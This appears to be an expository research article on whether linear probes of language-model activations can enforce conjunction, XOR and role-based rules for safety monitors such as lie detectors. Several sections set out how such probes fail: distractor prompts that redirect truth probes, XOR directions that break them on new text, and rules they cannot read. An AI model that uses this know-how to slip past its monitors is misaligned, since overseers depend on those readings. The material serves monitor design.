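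Adding the readings of the two separate concepts would be much more reliable for an AND. With 50 active concepts, the error rate of this sum is 0.07% (see the earlier table of crosstalk errors). The pair direction has less noise than the sum only when fewer than five concepts are active.

XOR needs the pair direction, and the weight of −2 doubles that direction's noise. The total noise, including that from the two separate concepts, is √2·s/√D. With ten active concepts, the total noise is 0.22 and about 1% of readings are wrong. With 50, it is 1.1 and about a third are wrong.

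Choosing the pair directions more carefully can't reduce the average crosstalk much. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound on the mean squared crosstalk between F directions in D dimensions, for any linear readouts scaled to read 1 on their own directions. The bound is (F − D)/(D(F − 1)), which is close to 1/D when F is much larger than D, and random directions almost reach it.

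A model can still reduce the noise by computing fewer pairs. If it computes only one pair in a hundred, 50 active concepts activate about 12 stored pairs, and the noise in their readings falls to about 0.05. A rule that depends on a stored combination is therefore much easier to read if the model learned that particular combination than if a layer mixes it with many others.

### Computing takes more room than storing

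The number of bits in a model's weights limits how many chosen combinations it can compute. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network whose weights determine an ordered list of M pairwise ANDs. Different lists require different weights, and the same M ANDs can be listed in M! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(M!) bits. This bound grows like M log M and is about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs.

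If the network has a fixed number of D × D weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, D must therefore be at least of order √(M log M), so a network of width D can compute at most on the order of D²/log D ANDs. Adler and Shavit prove that this limit holds even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs smaller than one half. Storing the M results takes far fewer dimensions, about log M, if only a few of them are 1 at a time.

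They also construct a network with about √M·log M neurons that computes any such list without errors if at most two input concepts are active. For s active concepts, the network needs about s·2ˢ·log m times as many neurons. At s = 50, s·2ˢ alone exceeds 10¹⁶, so the construction is practical only when very few concepts are active.

The universal-AND layer does not break the lower bound, even though it makes about m²/2 ANDs readable with far fewer neurons. The layer always computes the same function, and the readout vectors select the pairs. The neuron count leaves out the weights in those vectors. This suits a monitor, because its designer supplies the readout vectors, but a model that uses particular ANDs in later layers has to store the vectors in its own weights.

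### What trained networks learn

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the universal-AND task. The main experiments used 100 concepts with three active at a time, 1,000 ReLUs and a linear readout for each of the 4,950 pairs. The networks learned the task, but their circuit differed from the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Every neuron took input from every concept, and each weight had one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the concepts and −0.25 for the rest.

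For any pair a and b, the neurons fall into four groups. The table gives their approximate outputs when the bias is 0.05 and no other concepts are active.

| a | b | Both weights positive | Only a's positive | Only b's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

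Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives exactly a AND b. This is the same readout as for random layers, which subtracts the opposite-sign neurons from the same-sign neurons. Newgas found a similar pattern after freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout. The two-valued weights lowered the loss (the error that training minimises) only by a constant factor.

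The networks shared neurons between pairs even when there were enough for one per pair. Newgas estimates that the variance of each reading grows like s²/D, which agrees with the crosstalk calculation above. He also estimates that the networks' solution beats the sparse construction when few concepts are active. With about ten or more active concepts, training began to produce worse solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than concepts. In some networks, the first layer stayed close to its initial random weights. Others output about 0.4(a + b) for each pair, which is proportional to the sum of the two concepts and contains no AND.

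These networks had separate inputs for each concept and a loss that gave extra weight to the rare cases in which at least one concept of a pair was active. A dispute about a different toy model shows how much such choices matter. Braun and colleagues introduced this model, called "compressed computation", in 2025. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and must output the ReLU of each with only 50 neurons. A simple baseline computes 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

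Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network added its input to its output by way of overlapping random directions, which mixed the 100 numbers slightly. In effect, the training target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. Three controls pointed to M as the source of the advantage:

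- With M = 0, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- With random mixing matrices, the advantage grew with the size of M up to a point.
- A network trained with mixing returned to the baseline loss as soon as training continued on unmixed targets.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error. This could matter because the two losses can rank errors differently. Suppose a network can make an error of 1 on half its outputs and 0 on the rest, or an error of 0.75 on all of them. The first option has the lower mean squared error (0.5 against 0.56), but the second has the lower mean fourth power (0.32 against 0.5).

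In the experiment, squared error again produced networks that computed only half the outputs. With the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 about equally well, and the baseline's loss was about 28 times as high. Each input used five to seven neurons, and 10 to 12 inputs shared each neuron, much like the random subsets in the universal-AND construction. To test this explanation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the values that one input produced in its neurons and placed them on another input's neurons. In every case, the largest output was then the one for the second input.

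Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks. They calculated how many features can be active at once with every feature still guaranteed to be linearly readable. This limit fell to 1 in networks trained with squared error. In networks trained with the fourth power of the error, it grew with width, reaching about 10.5 at 400 neurons.

*Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* (2026) studies a task closer to a monitor's list of rules, in which a network has to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. This is an OR of many ANDs, so no single weighted sum of the names can do it. The trained network partly used the same mechanism as a hand-designed network.

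Small networks can learn to share neurons between many functions, but whether they do depends on the task, the loss and the number of active inputs. Language models are trained with a different loss and on text whose concepts are correlated, so we can't infer from these experiments how many conjunctions language models compute.

### Decodable or used

Since random layers make pairwise ANDs readable, a successful probe for threat AND payment doesn't show that the model uses the combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect may also explain why probes can find arbitrary XORs in language models. The ablation experiments described in the first section showed a similar gap between what can be read from the model and what it uses for single concepts. Switching off the components that determined the next word barely changed the concept scores.

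A designer can check whether a layer contains more than the sum of two concepts by averaging its activations over four kinds of text and computing

(both) − (threat only) − (payment only) + (neither)

If the texts are otherwise similar, the additive model predicts a result close to zero. If the model has written the conjunction along a direction v_both, the result is v_both. But an untrained layer also gives a nonzero result, so the designer should compare the trained model's result with that of a copy with random weights. To find out whether the model uses the direction, the designer has to change the activation along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

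There is some evidence that language models treat the directions of concepts differently from other directions. A network that computes in superposition over many layers should correct small errors, so its output should respond differently to small changes along the directions it uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by perturbing activations and fitting an exponent to the response. An exponent of 2 allows at most D special directions, which is too few for superposition, while a higher exponent allows more. The fitted exponent was above 2 for several kinds of direction associated with concepts and about 2 for random directions. These results support error correction in general, but they don't show which conjunctions a model computes.

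A monitor can use a direction that the model doesn't use, as long as the reading is accurate. But such a direction may be one of many that a layer mixes together, with noise that grows in proportion to s. Nothing in training favors keeping the direction in place, so it might also move when the developer fine-tunes the model.

### Is a conjunction a concept of its own?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a criterion for deciding which directions count as basic concepts, or atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and that the possible texts cover every combination of that many atoms at varied strengths. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes all activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some texts.

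Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is convenient until they need to describe a tree on its own, which they have to call a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Likewise, if the activation of an extortion note is just v_threat + v_payment, extortion isn't an atom, because threats and payment requests also occur separately.

A dictionary learned from data may still have an entry for extortion. Researchers usually learn such dictionaries with sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each activation from a few learned directions. When two atoms often occur together, a small dictionary can save space by merging them into one direction, which Peng and colleagues call a molecule. They expect molecules to split into atoms as the dictionary grows.

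Their experiments on two text-embedding models support this. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries. One dictionary with 512 entries had a single direction for words beginning with "a". A dictionary with 2,048 entries instead had directions for mixtures, such as "a" with "ab" and "a" with "ap". In a dictionary with 131,072 entries, "a", "ab" and "ap" each had its own direction.

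A molecule such as v_threat + v_payment gives a monitor nothing beyond the separate concepts. Reading along it is the same as adding the two concepts' readings, so it has the same margin for an AND and can't help with an XOR.

If the model computes the AND and writes it along a further direction, the activation becomes v_threat + v_payment + v_both. The conjunction is then a concept of its own, but its direction isn't unique. Since v_both appears only when the threat is present, the same activation also equals

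(1 + λ)v_threat + v_payment + (v_both − λv_threat)

for any λ. Peng and colleagues use this identity for concepts such as "jazz" and "music", where one implies the other. Both descriptions agree on which texts contain the conjunction, but they assign it different directions. A dictionary entry that is active only on extortion notes could therefore point partly away from the threat direction, and a linear readout along it would score a threat with a payment request lower than the conjunction's own direction would. Before using such an entry as a readout, a designer should test it on threats alone and payment requests alone, as well as on extortion notes.

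## Can XOR be read linearly from a language model?

A lie is a mismatch between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes, which makes it an XOR. Saying "yes" while believing "no" is a lie, and so is saying "no" while believing "yes", but the other two combinations are honest. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) defines a language model's dishonesty as output that contradicts knowledge encoded in the model. An agent can mislabel its actions in the same two ways, by reporting a failed test as passed or a passed test as failed.

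Refusals are another example. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) define a "policy mismatch" as complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, which is the XOR of "risky request" and "refusal". They trained a probe for each concept and combined the two scores. A weighted sum of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a readout that could also multiply the scores reached 0.976.

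The figure of 0.906 looks high, given that a weighted sum can't compute XOR. With exact readings and four equally common combinations, every weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5 on an XOR. It can do better only if the combinations are not equally common. For example, if nine in ten mismatches are harmful compliance and the rest are needless refusals, a readout that adds points for risk and subtracts them for refusal reaches 0.9. But it ranks every needless refusal below every acceptable response, so it never catches needless refusals.

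These readouts use only the two scores. A linear probe on the full activation can do better if the model stores the XOR along a separate direction, and there is evidence that models do this even for XORs with no apparent use.

### Alice, Bob and "not"

In January 2024 Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such useless XORs in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks took roughly 1,500 of that paper's statements about cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each negation the same name as its original statement. The three concepts were whether the name is Alice, whether the sentence contains "not", and whether the statement is true. Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements for training and 20% for testing.

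The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is true for both "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States". There is no obvious reason for a model to group these two sentences together, but a linear probe for this XOR was almost perfect. If the activation were only a sum of the directions for "Alice" and "not", the best linear probe would score 75%, because it would get only three of the four combinations right, as an OR does.

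Marks then centred the negated and the plain statements separately by subtracting each group's average activation. This removes the difference in averages that a linear probe needs to detect "not". But the XOR is true for half of the statements in each group, so it contributes equally to both averages, and linear probes could still read it after the subtraction. Marks got the same result with the name at the end of the sentence, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

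Another researcher had less success repeating the finding with a different model and with the two names placed in front of Amazon reviews. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%, no better than computing OR instead. This preliminary result suggests that models don't store every XOR equally well.

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA-2-13B's matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. "Alice" and "not" remained linearly readable, since even a scrambled network represents the same word the same way each time. The probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy.

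### Why would a model store a useless XOR?

Marks and other researchers discussed several explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fits the shuffled-weights result? |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers compute many combinations in case later layers need them | Unneeded XORs fade in later layers and in heavily compressed models | Yes |
| The XOR is a by-product of other concepts that the model uses | XOR directions are weak and exist only in trained models | Yes |
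| Computing two concepts with shared components distorts both | XORs appear even in small trained networks with no use for them | Yes, if the distortion comes from learned components |
| Any stack of random nonlinear layers makes XORs readable | Shuffling the weights makes little difference | No |

Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested why a model might compute XORs in advance. If a model stores a, b and a XOR b along separate directions, a linear readout can recover every Boolean function of a and b. Early layers can't determine which function a text will require, so computing many combinations and discarding most of them later might help. Shah also argued that an XOR with "not" may be more useful than it looks, because interpreting a negation requires this kind of operation. The negation argument doesn't apply to the XOR of "true" and "banana".

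The by-product explanation is that a probe can detect a conjunction by combining weak signals from other concepts the model represents. It is useful for a model to represent "first name Michael AND last name Jordan", but not "Alice AND not". However, the model may represent many other concepts that each correlate slightly with "Alice AND not", beyond their correlation with its two parts. Marks considered this the most likely explanation, although it would be surprising if combining such weak signals gave near-perfect accuracy.

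Distortion could arise in the attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. If the same head carries information about both the name and the negation, attention to "not" leaves less attention for "Alice", which slightly changes how "Alice" is represented in the activation. A linear probe can detect this small change as long as it is consistent.

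The shuffled model's failure does not contradict the theorem of Hänni and colleagues that random layers make pairwise ANDs readable. The theorem guarantees that a suitable readout exists, but not that a probe with more than 5,000 weights to fit can find it from about 2,400 training statements. The signal may also be very small. If a neuron's input has a standard deviation of 1 and two concepts each raise it by 0.1, each concept raises the neuron's average output by about 0.05. Their joint effect, which an XOR probe needs, is only about 0.004.

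A participant in the discussion ran a small simulation that fits this account, passing vectors of random +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers. XORs were not readable when every entry was an independent concept, but they became readable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, which gives each concept a larger share of every neuron's input. Random layers could therefore still help make XORs readable in trained models, where concepts are often redundant.

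### What XOR directions do to ordinary probes

XOR directions also affect probes for single concepts. Suppose a designer trains a probe for threats (a) only on customer-service chats, where "the text is fiction" (b) is always false. On this training set, a XOR b has the same value as a. Both therefore match the training labels, so the probe uses both directions.

Let the presence of a add a vector of length α, and let a XOR b add a perpendicular vector of length β. In the training data, texts with a threat differ from texts without one by the sum of these vectors. A probe along this difference gives the following scores, apart from a constant, if b's own direction is perpendicular to both:

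| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Not fiction (training data) | 0 | α² + β² |
| Fiction | β² | α² |

The threshold lies halfway between the two training scores, at (α² + β²)/2. If the XOR direction is as strong as the threat direction (α = β), both scores for fiction fall exactly on the threshold and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR direction is stronger, the probe labels both fiction cases wrongly.

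Marks found this consequence alarming, because nearly every deployment differs from the training data in some concept that was constant during training. If all XORs were as strong as the concepts they combine, linear probes would almost never work on new kinds of text. But they often do, and in Marks's data a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements.

Shah and others replied that the basic concepts are probably much stronger than their XORs. An XOR that arises as a by-product should be weak, and training should not produce large weights for an XOR that barely improves the model's predictions. Marks's data support this. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components (the directions in which the activations varied most and third most), while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component on.

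The table shows how much weaker the XORs have to be. It assumes that noise is equal in all directions and that the probe for a is 99.9% accurate when b is false, as in training.

| Strength of the XOR direction (β/α) | Accuracy of the probe for a when b is true | Accuracy of a separate probe for a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 99% |
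| 1.2 | 29% | 99% |

At this noise level, an XOR direction strong enough for a probe to read almost perfectly would seriously reduce the accuracy of the probe for a. With a third of the noise, a probe can read an XOR direction of strength 0.3 with 99.6% accuracy, while the probe for a makes almost no errors when b changes. Marks's two observations, that XOR probes are accurate and that truth probes generalise, are therefore compatible. Accuracy near 100% shows that the XOR direction is strong relative to the noise, but not how strong it is relative to the basic concepts.

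Weak XORs can together still make a probe much less accurate. If n background concepts are constant in training and all change in deployment, the gap between the two scores shrinks from α² + nβ² to α² − nβ². At a strength of 0.3, eleven such changes bring the probe close to chance. This would fit the common experience that probes gradually get worse as texts become less like the training data, although other causes, such as changed correlations between concepts, have the same effect.

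Varying a background concept during training solves the problem for that concept, because its XOR with *a* no longer predicts *a*. A designer can do this for fiction or negation, but not for every concept the model represents.

Newgas suggests that probes favour basic concepts, even when the XOR can also be read linearly, because probe training usually penalises large weights and reading the XOR takes larger ones. In the small network described earlier, with four groups of neurons for each pair of concepts, reading a single concept takes weights of at most 4 on the groups' outputs, while reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. Newgas notes that one common type of penalty can reverse this preference in some networks.

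Negation is an exception to the rule that XORs are weak. In Marks's data, truth probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones than from statements with "Alice:" to statements with "Bob:". The XOR of "true" and "not" indicates whether the city and country match, and its direction is the polarity-dependent direction t_P from the earlier section on negation. Based on the shares of variance that Poulis and colleagues measured at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this direction is about 1.9 times as strong as the general truth direction, which is consistent with the backwards rankings they found at that layer.

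Either concept could arguably be the basic one here. A model can look up whether Paris is in France and then combine the answer with "not" to get the truth of the sentence, so truth is itself an XOR. The model also needs this XOR, and its direction became the stronger of the two in the middle layers. Shah expected such exceptions, in which a useful XOR becomes as strong as any basic concept.

### How XORs misled unsupervised truth probes

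Marks ran these experiments because of a puzzle in the results of Farquhar and colleagues, who had tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a model knows without labelled examples. CCS turns each question into two texts, one ending in a positive answer and one in a negative answer. It centres the model's activations for the positive and negative texts separately, so that a probe can't just detect which answer is at the end. It then trains a probe whose outputs on the two texts should add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation do, and should not both be near 0.5.

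Farquhar and colleagues applied CCS and two other unsupervised methods to film reviews, using activations from Chinchilla-70B. All three could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% because the probes had learned to detect the random word instead. CCS detected it perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values.

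A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, the methods predicted Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still predicted what she would say about the cases those views covered.

Marks objected that a probe for "banana" should fail the CCS test. It gives the same output for both versions of a question, so the outputs add up to 0 or 2, not 1. Shah replied that the probe had found an XOR:

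| Random word | Output for the version ending "positive" | Output for the version ending "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

The outputs in each row add up to 1, as CCS requires. To get an answer for each question, CCS averages the first output with 1 minus the second, which gives 1 for every banana question and 0 for every shed question. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the question. Centring doesn't prevent this, for the same reason it didn't remove the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

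More thorough centring would not solve this, because the intended target, truth, is also an XOR with the appended answer. For example, "The sentiment of this review is positive" is correct when the review's sentiment matches the appended answer. Removing every XOR with the appended answer would therefore remove truth as well.

The distractors show that a lie detector's belief probe can fail before the detector computes any XOR. If the probe has learned Alice's opinion, the detector flags any statement by the model that contradicts Alice, including honest, correct ones. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that future unsupervised methods will also struggle to separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Labelled examples that pair each character with both true and false opinions would at least reveal this failure.

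### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists studied the same trade-off between reading XORs and generalising before it came up in language models. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory, show nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that their response to a particular combination of conditions isn't the sum of their responses to each. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task and found that such neurons raise the dimensionality of the population's activity. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that this is useful because the number of distinctions a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the dimensionality.

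If the activation is the sum of two concept directions, the four combinations of the concepts form a parallelogram in a plane. XOR can't be read linearly because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Moving the points within the plane can make XOR readable, but only by making some other Boolean function unreadable. In three dimensions, the four points can form a tetrahedron, with the extra dimension as the XOR direction. A plane can then separate any subset of the points from the rest, so all 16 Boolean functions of the two concepts can be read linearly.

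The extra dimension seems to matter for behaviour. According to *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and its Interdisciplinary Applications* (2023), the dimensionality of the monkeys' prefrontal activity collapsed when they made errors. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if other brain areas read that activity roughly linearly.

However, high dimensionality makes it harder to generalise. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes a range of codes, from random, high-dimensional patterns to one-dimensional codes. The random patterns support many distinctions but generalise poorly. One-dimensional codes generalise well but keep only the information a single task needs. Codes that give each variable its own direction lie in between.

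Researchers measure generalisation much as Marks tested probes across "Alice:" and "Bob:". *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a linear decoder that learns to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. If the four stimuli form a square, the decoder also works on blue shapes. If they form a regular tetrahedron, the XOR of shape and colour is as strong as shape itself, which is the α = β case above, and the decoder does no better than chance on blue shapes.

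A flattened tetrahedron avoids most of the conflict because its weak XOR direction can still be read at low noise and doesn't disturb the other directions much. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) found that activity in both brain areas was high-dimensional but still supported this kind of generalisation. Simulated neural networks behaved similarly. Training may produce the same compromise in language models.

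The brain also appears to encode combinations of features that, like the useless XORs, don't help with the task. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* examined neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex that encode two unrelated features. Combining these features would not help any linear readout relevant to the monkeys' task, but the survey of reservoir computing cites the paper as evidence that the neurons mix them anyway. The proposed explanation is that mixing makes a code more resistant to noise, whatever the readout. Nobody in the discussion of Marks's results seems to have considered this explanation for language models, and it would be worth testing.

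Learning can also reduce the mixing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* recorded 376 neurons in two macaques, starting from the first session, as they learned a task in which the XOR of a colour and a shape predicted a reward. Activity was high-dimensional at first and became low-dimensional as the animals learned, while a readout of the XOR began to generalise across conditions. This resembles the first explanation in the table above, in which a network starts with many combinations and keeps the ones it needs. But the monkeys' activity changed over weeks of training, while the explanation is about changes from layer to layer in a trained model.

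### XORs of three or more concepts

If a model stored the XOR of every pair of concepts it represents, it would also have to store the XOR of each result with a third concept, and so on. The 23 concepts in GAVEL have more than eight million XORs of two or more concepts, and about half of them are true on any text with at least one of the 23 concepts. Superposition depends on few concepts being active at once, so no model of ordinary width could store them all. Shah expected XORs of more concepts to be rarer and weaker, whether they are by-products or features the model has learned to compute.

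Lee and Kondor tested three-way XOR in two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, with texts such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." At every layer they tested, linear probes classified each of the three facts perfectly. A readout that computed Boolean functions from the three probe scores needed products of two scores for an XOR and of all three for a three-way XOR. This confirms the logic on real probe scores, but because the readouts used only those scores, it doesn't show whether the full activations contain a direction for the three-way XOR.

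A network can learn a direction for XOR when its task requires it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on a rule in which each cell's next value is the XOR of three neighbouring cells. In one of them, the output of a second-layer neuron averaged 1.00 when the XOR was true and 0.00 when it was false. The right answer could not be read from the activations after the first layer, but could be read with 100% accuracy after the second.

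A model can't compute an XOR of concepts that it never processes together, as another of Lee and Kondor's experiments illustrates. A verb agrees with its subject when both are singular or both are plural, which is the negation of an XOR. Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, so the Pythia models couldn't compute whether they agreed. A weighted sum of probe scores for the two words predicted agreement with an AUROC of about 0.74, and a readout that could multiply the scores reached 0.90 to 0.96. Readouts fitted directly to the two full activations did 20 to 32 percentage points worse than the multiplying readout.

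A lie monitor may be in the same position. Suppose it reads the model's belief while the model processes a question, and the model's assertion later, from the answer. Adding the two readings can't reveal a mismatch. Unless the answer's activation already contains the comparison, the monitor has to compare the readings itself, for example by applying a threshold to each and checking whether the results differ.

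## Can a linear readout enforce rules about who does what to whom?

"The user threatens the manager" and "the manager threatens the user" contain the same concepts, but a company may want its monitor to respond differently to each. Under the additive model, both sentences have the same activation, v_user + v_threat + v_manager, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. A linear readout also fails on XOR, but in that case the activation contains enough information for a nonlinear readout to compute the answer.

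This problem is known as the superposition catastrophe, a name the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg coined in the 1980s. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) illustrates it with a green circle and a blue triangle, whose colour and shape vectors have the same sum as those of a blue circle and a green triangle. "Superposition" here means any sum of vectors, so the problem would remain even if every concept had its own perpendicular direction. How a network ties each feature to the right object is called the binding problem, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1981 paper by von der Malsburg.

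Safety rules often depend on roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model, and differs only in who has which role.

A model could avoid the problem by learning a separate concept for each combination, such as "user as threatener". McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the model would need an independent direction for every pairing of a word with a position. With binding, the model instead builds the direction for each pairing from the word and the position.

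### Binding by multiplication

In the common VSA described earlier, every symbol has a vector of +1s and −1s, and binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Here is an example with eight dimensions, two roles and two people:

| Symbol | Vector |
|---|---|
| Threatener (role) | + + + + − − − − |
| Victim (role) | + + − − + + − − |
| User | + − + − + − + − |
| Manager | + + + − − + + + |

To store "the user threatens the manager" and then find out who the threatener is:

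1. Multiply each person by their role. Threatener ⊙ user is + − + − − + − +, and victim ⊙ manager is + + − + − + − −.
2. Add the two products, which gives (2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, −2, 0).
3. Multiply the sum by the threatener vector. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, this cancels the role in the first product and leaves the user's vector, plus a leftover from the second product. The result is (2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, 2, 0).
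4. Take the dot product with each person's vector and divide by 8. The user scores 1 and the manager scores 0.

"The manager threatens the user" gives a different sum, (2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, −2, 0), and the same steps give 0 for the user and 1 for the manager. I chose these vectors so that the leftover terms cancel exactly. With random vectors, the leftover terms would add some crosstalk.

The role vectors are necessary because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. User ⊙ manager equals manager ⊙ user, so binding the two people's vectors directly to each other would record that the people are paired, but not who threatens whom.

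If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, elementwise multiplication becomes XOR. This XOR combines the entries of the two vectors, not the truth values of the two concepts. The vectors for "threatener" and "user" are fixed, so their product is the same whatever a text contains. The activation contains that product only when the user is the threatener. The product's presence is therefore more like an AND than an XOR, and it is a stricter condition than "the text mentions a user and a threatener", which is true of both sentences.

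Other VSAs bind vectors differently. Paul Smolensky's tensor product, from 1990, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, but two vectors with 4,096 entries each produce a table of almost 17 million numbers. Elementwise multiplication keeps only the diagonal of that table. Tony Plate's circular convolution, from the 1990s, instead sums the table along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. This also returns a vector of the original length, and it works with vectors of ordinary real numbers.

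### Rules about named people

Steps 3 and 4 of the example are equivalent to a single linear readout, because multiplying the activation by the threatener vector and then taking the dot product with the user's vector is the same as taking the activation's dot product with threatener ⊙ user. A rule that fires when the user is the threatener therefore needs one direction and one threshold. The same is true of a rule that fires when the user threatens the manager, which is an AND of two bound pairs. Adding threatener ⊙ user and victim ⊙ manager gives a direction along which "the user threatens the manager" scores 2 and "the manager threatens the user" scores 0.

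The drawback is that each person-role pair needs its own direction, so 1,000 people and five roles require 5,000 directions. A designer who knows the symbols' vectors can compute them, but one who has to learn the directions from examples needs examples of every pair.

Crosstalk is also a problem for rules about groups. Suppose a monitor should fire when the threatener is any of 200 employees, D is 4,096 and the activation holds ten bound pairs. Adding the 200 directions into one readout gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so about 24% of readings fall on the wrong side of a threshold at ½. If each employee has a separate readout and threshold, the standard deviation of the noise in each reading is 0.05. A single direction can also work if every employee's vector contains a shared "employee" component. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the activation contains threatener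 ⊙ employee whenever any employee makes the threat, including one the designer didn't know about.

Binding hardly reduces how much a vector can hold. Clarkson and colleagues analyse a VSA that rounds every entry of a bundle to +1 or −1. They show that D of order s·log(m/δ) is enough to test whether a given pair is among s stored pairs, where m is the total number of symbols and δ is the failure probability. Their bound for bundles of single symbols has the same form. The proof for pairs assumes that roles and fillers (the things that occupy the roles) come from separate sets of symbols, and that each role occurs only once in the bundle.

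Clarkson and colleagues also study bundles without rounding, where the analysis is harder because bound vectors aren't independent. For example, multiplying a ⊙ b by b ⊙ c gives a ⊙ c. To estimate the size of a bundle of pairs with relative error ε, they need D of order log³(s/(εδ))/ε², compared with log(1/δ)/ε² for single symbols. For products of k symbols, the logarithm is raised to the power k + 1 and the bound gains a factor that grows faster than exponentially in k, so the guarantee becomes weak for long bindings.

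These tests check pairs that the designer names in advance. Finding out which pairs a bundle contains is harder, because green ⊙ circle resembles neither "green" nor "circle". Deng and Raviv take their vectors from an error-correcting code. This lets an algorithm first separate the bound objects in a sum, then solve linear equations to split each object into its attributes.

### Rules that compare two people

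Many useful rules don't refer to specific people. For example, a bank may want to flag every transfer whose sender is not the account holder. With two customers, Alice and Bob, this rule is the XOR of "the sender is Alice" and "the holder is Alice", which no weighted sum of those two features can compute.

Adding more customers doesn't help. For any two customers, the two legitimate transfers involve the same senders and account holders as the two mismatched ones, so both pairs have the same total score. If the readout never flags a legitimate transfer, neither legitimate score exceeds the threshold, so at most one of the mismatched scores can. The readout can therefore catch at most half of all possible mismatches. It can reach half by numbering the customers and flagging a transfer when the sender's number is higher than the holder's, but this rule is useless for security.

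A readout that multiplies entries of the activation together can enforce the rule for everyone at once. It unbinds the sender and the holder and takes the dot product of the two results:

(a ⊙ r_sender)·(a ⊙ r_holder)/D

where r_sender and r_holder are the role vectors. Apart from crosstalk, this gives 2 when the two people are the same and 0 otherwise. (It gives 2 rather than 1 because the leftovers from unbinding also match.) The readout needs no list of customers, so it works for new ones. Its noise grows in proportion to the number of bound pairs rather than to the square root. With ten pairs and D = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.26, against a margin of 1. If the designer does have a list, it is more reliable to identify the sender and the holder separately and then compare their names.

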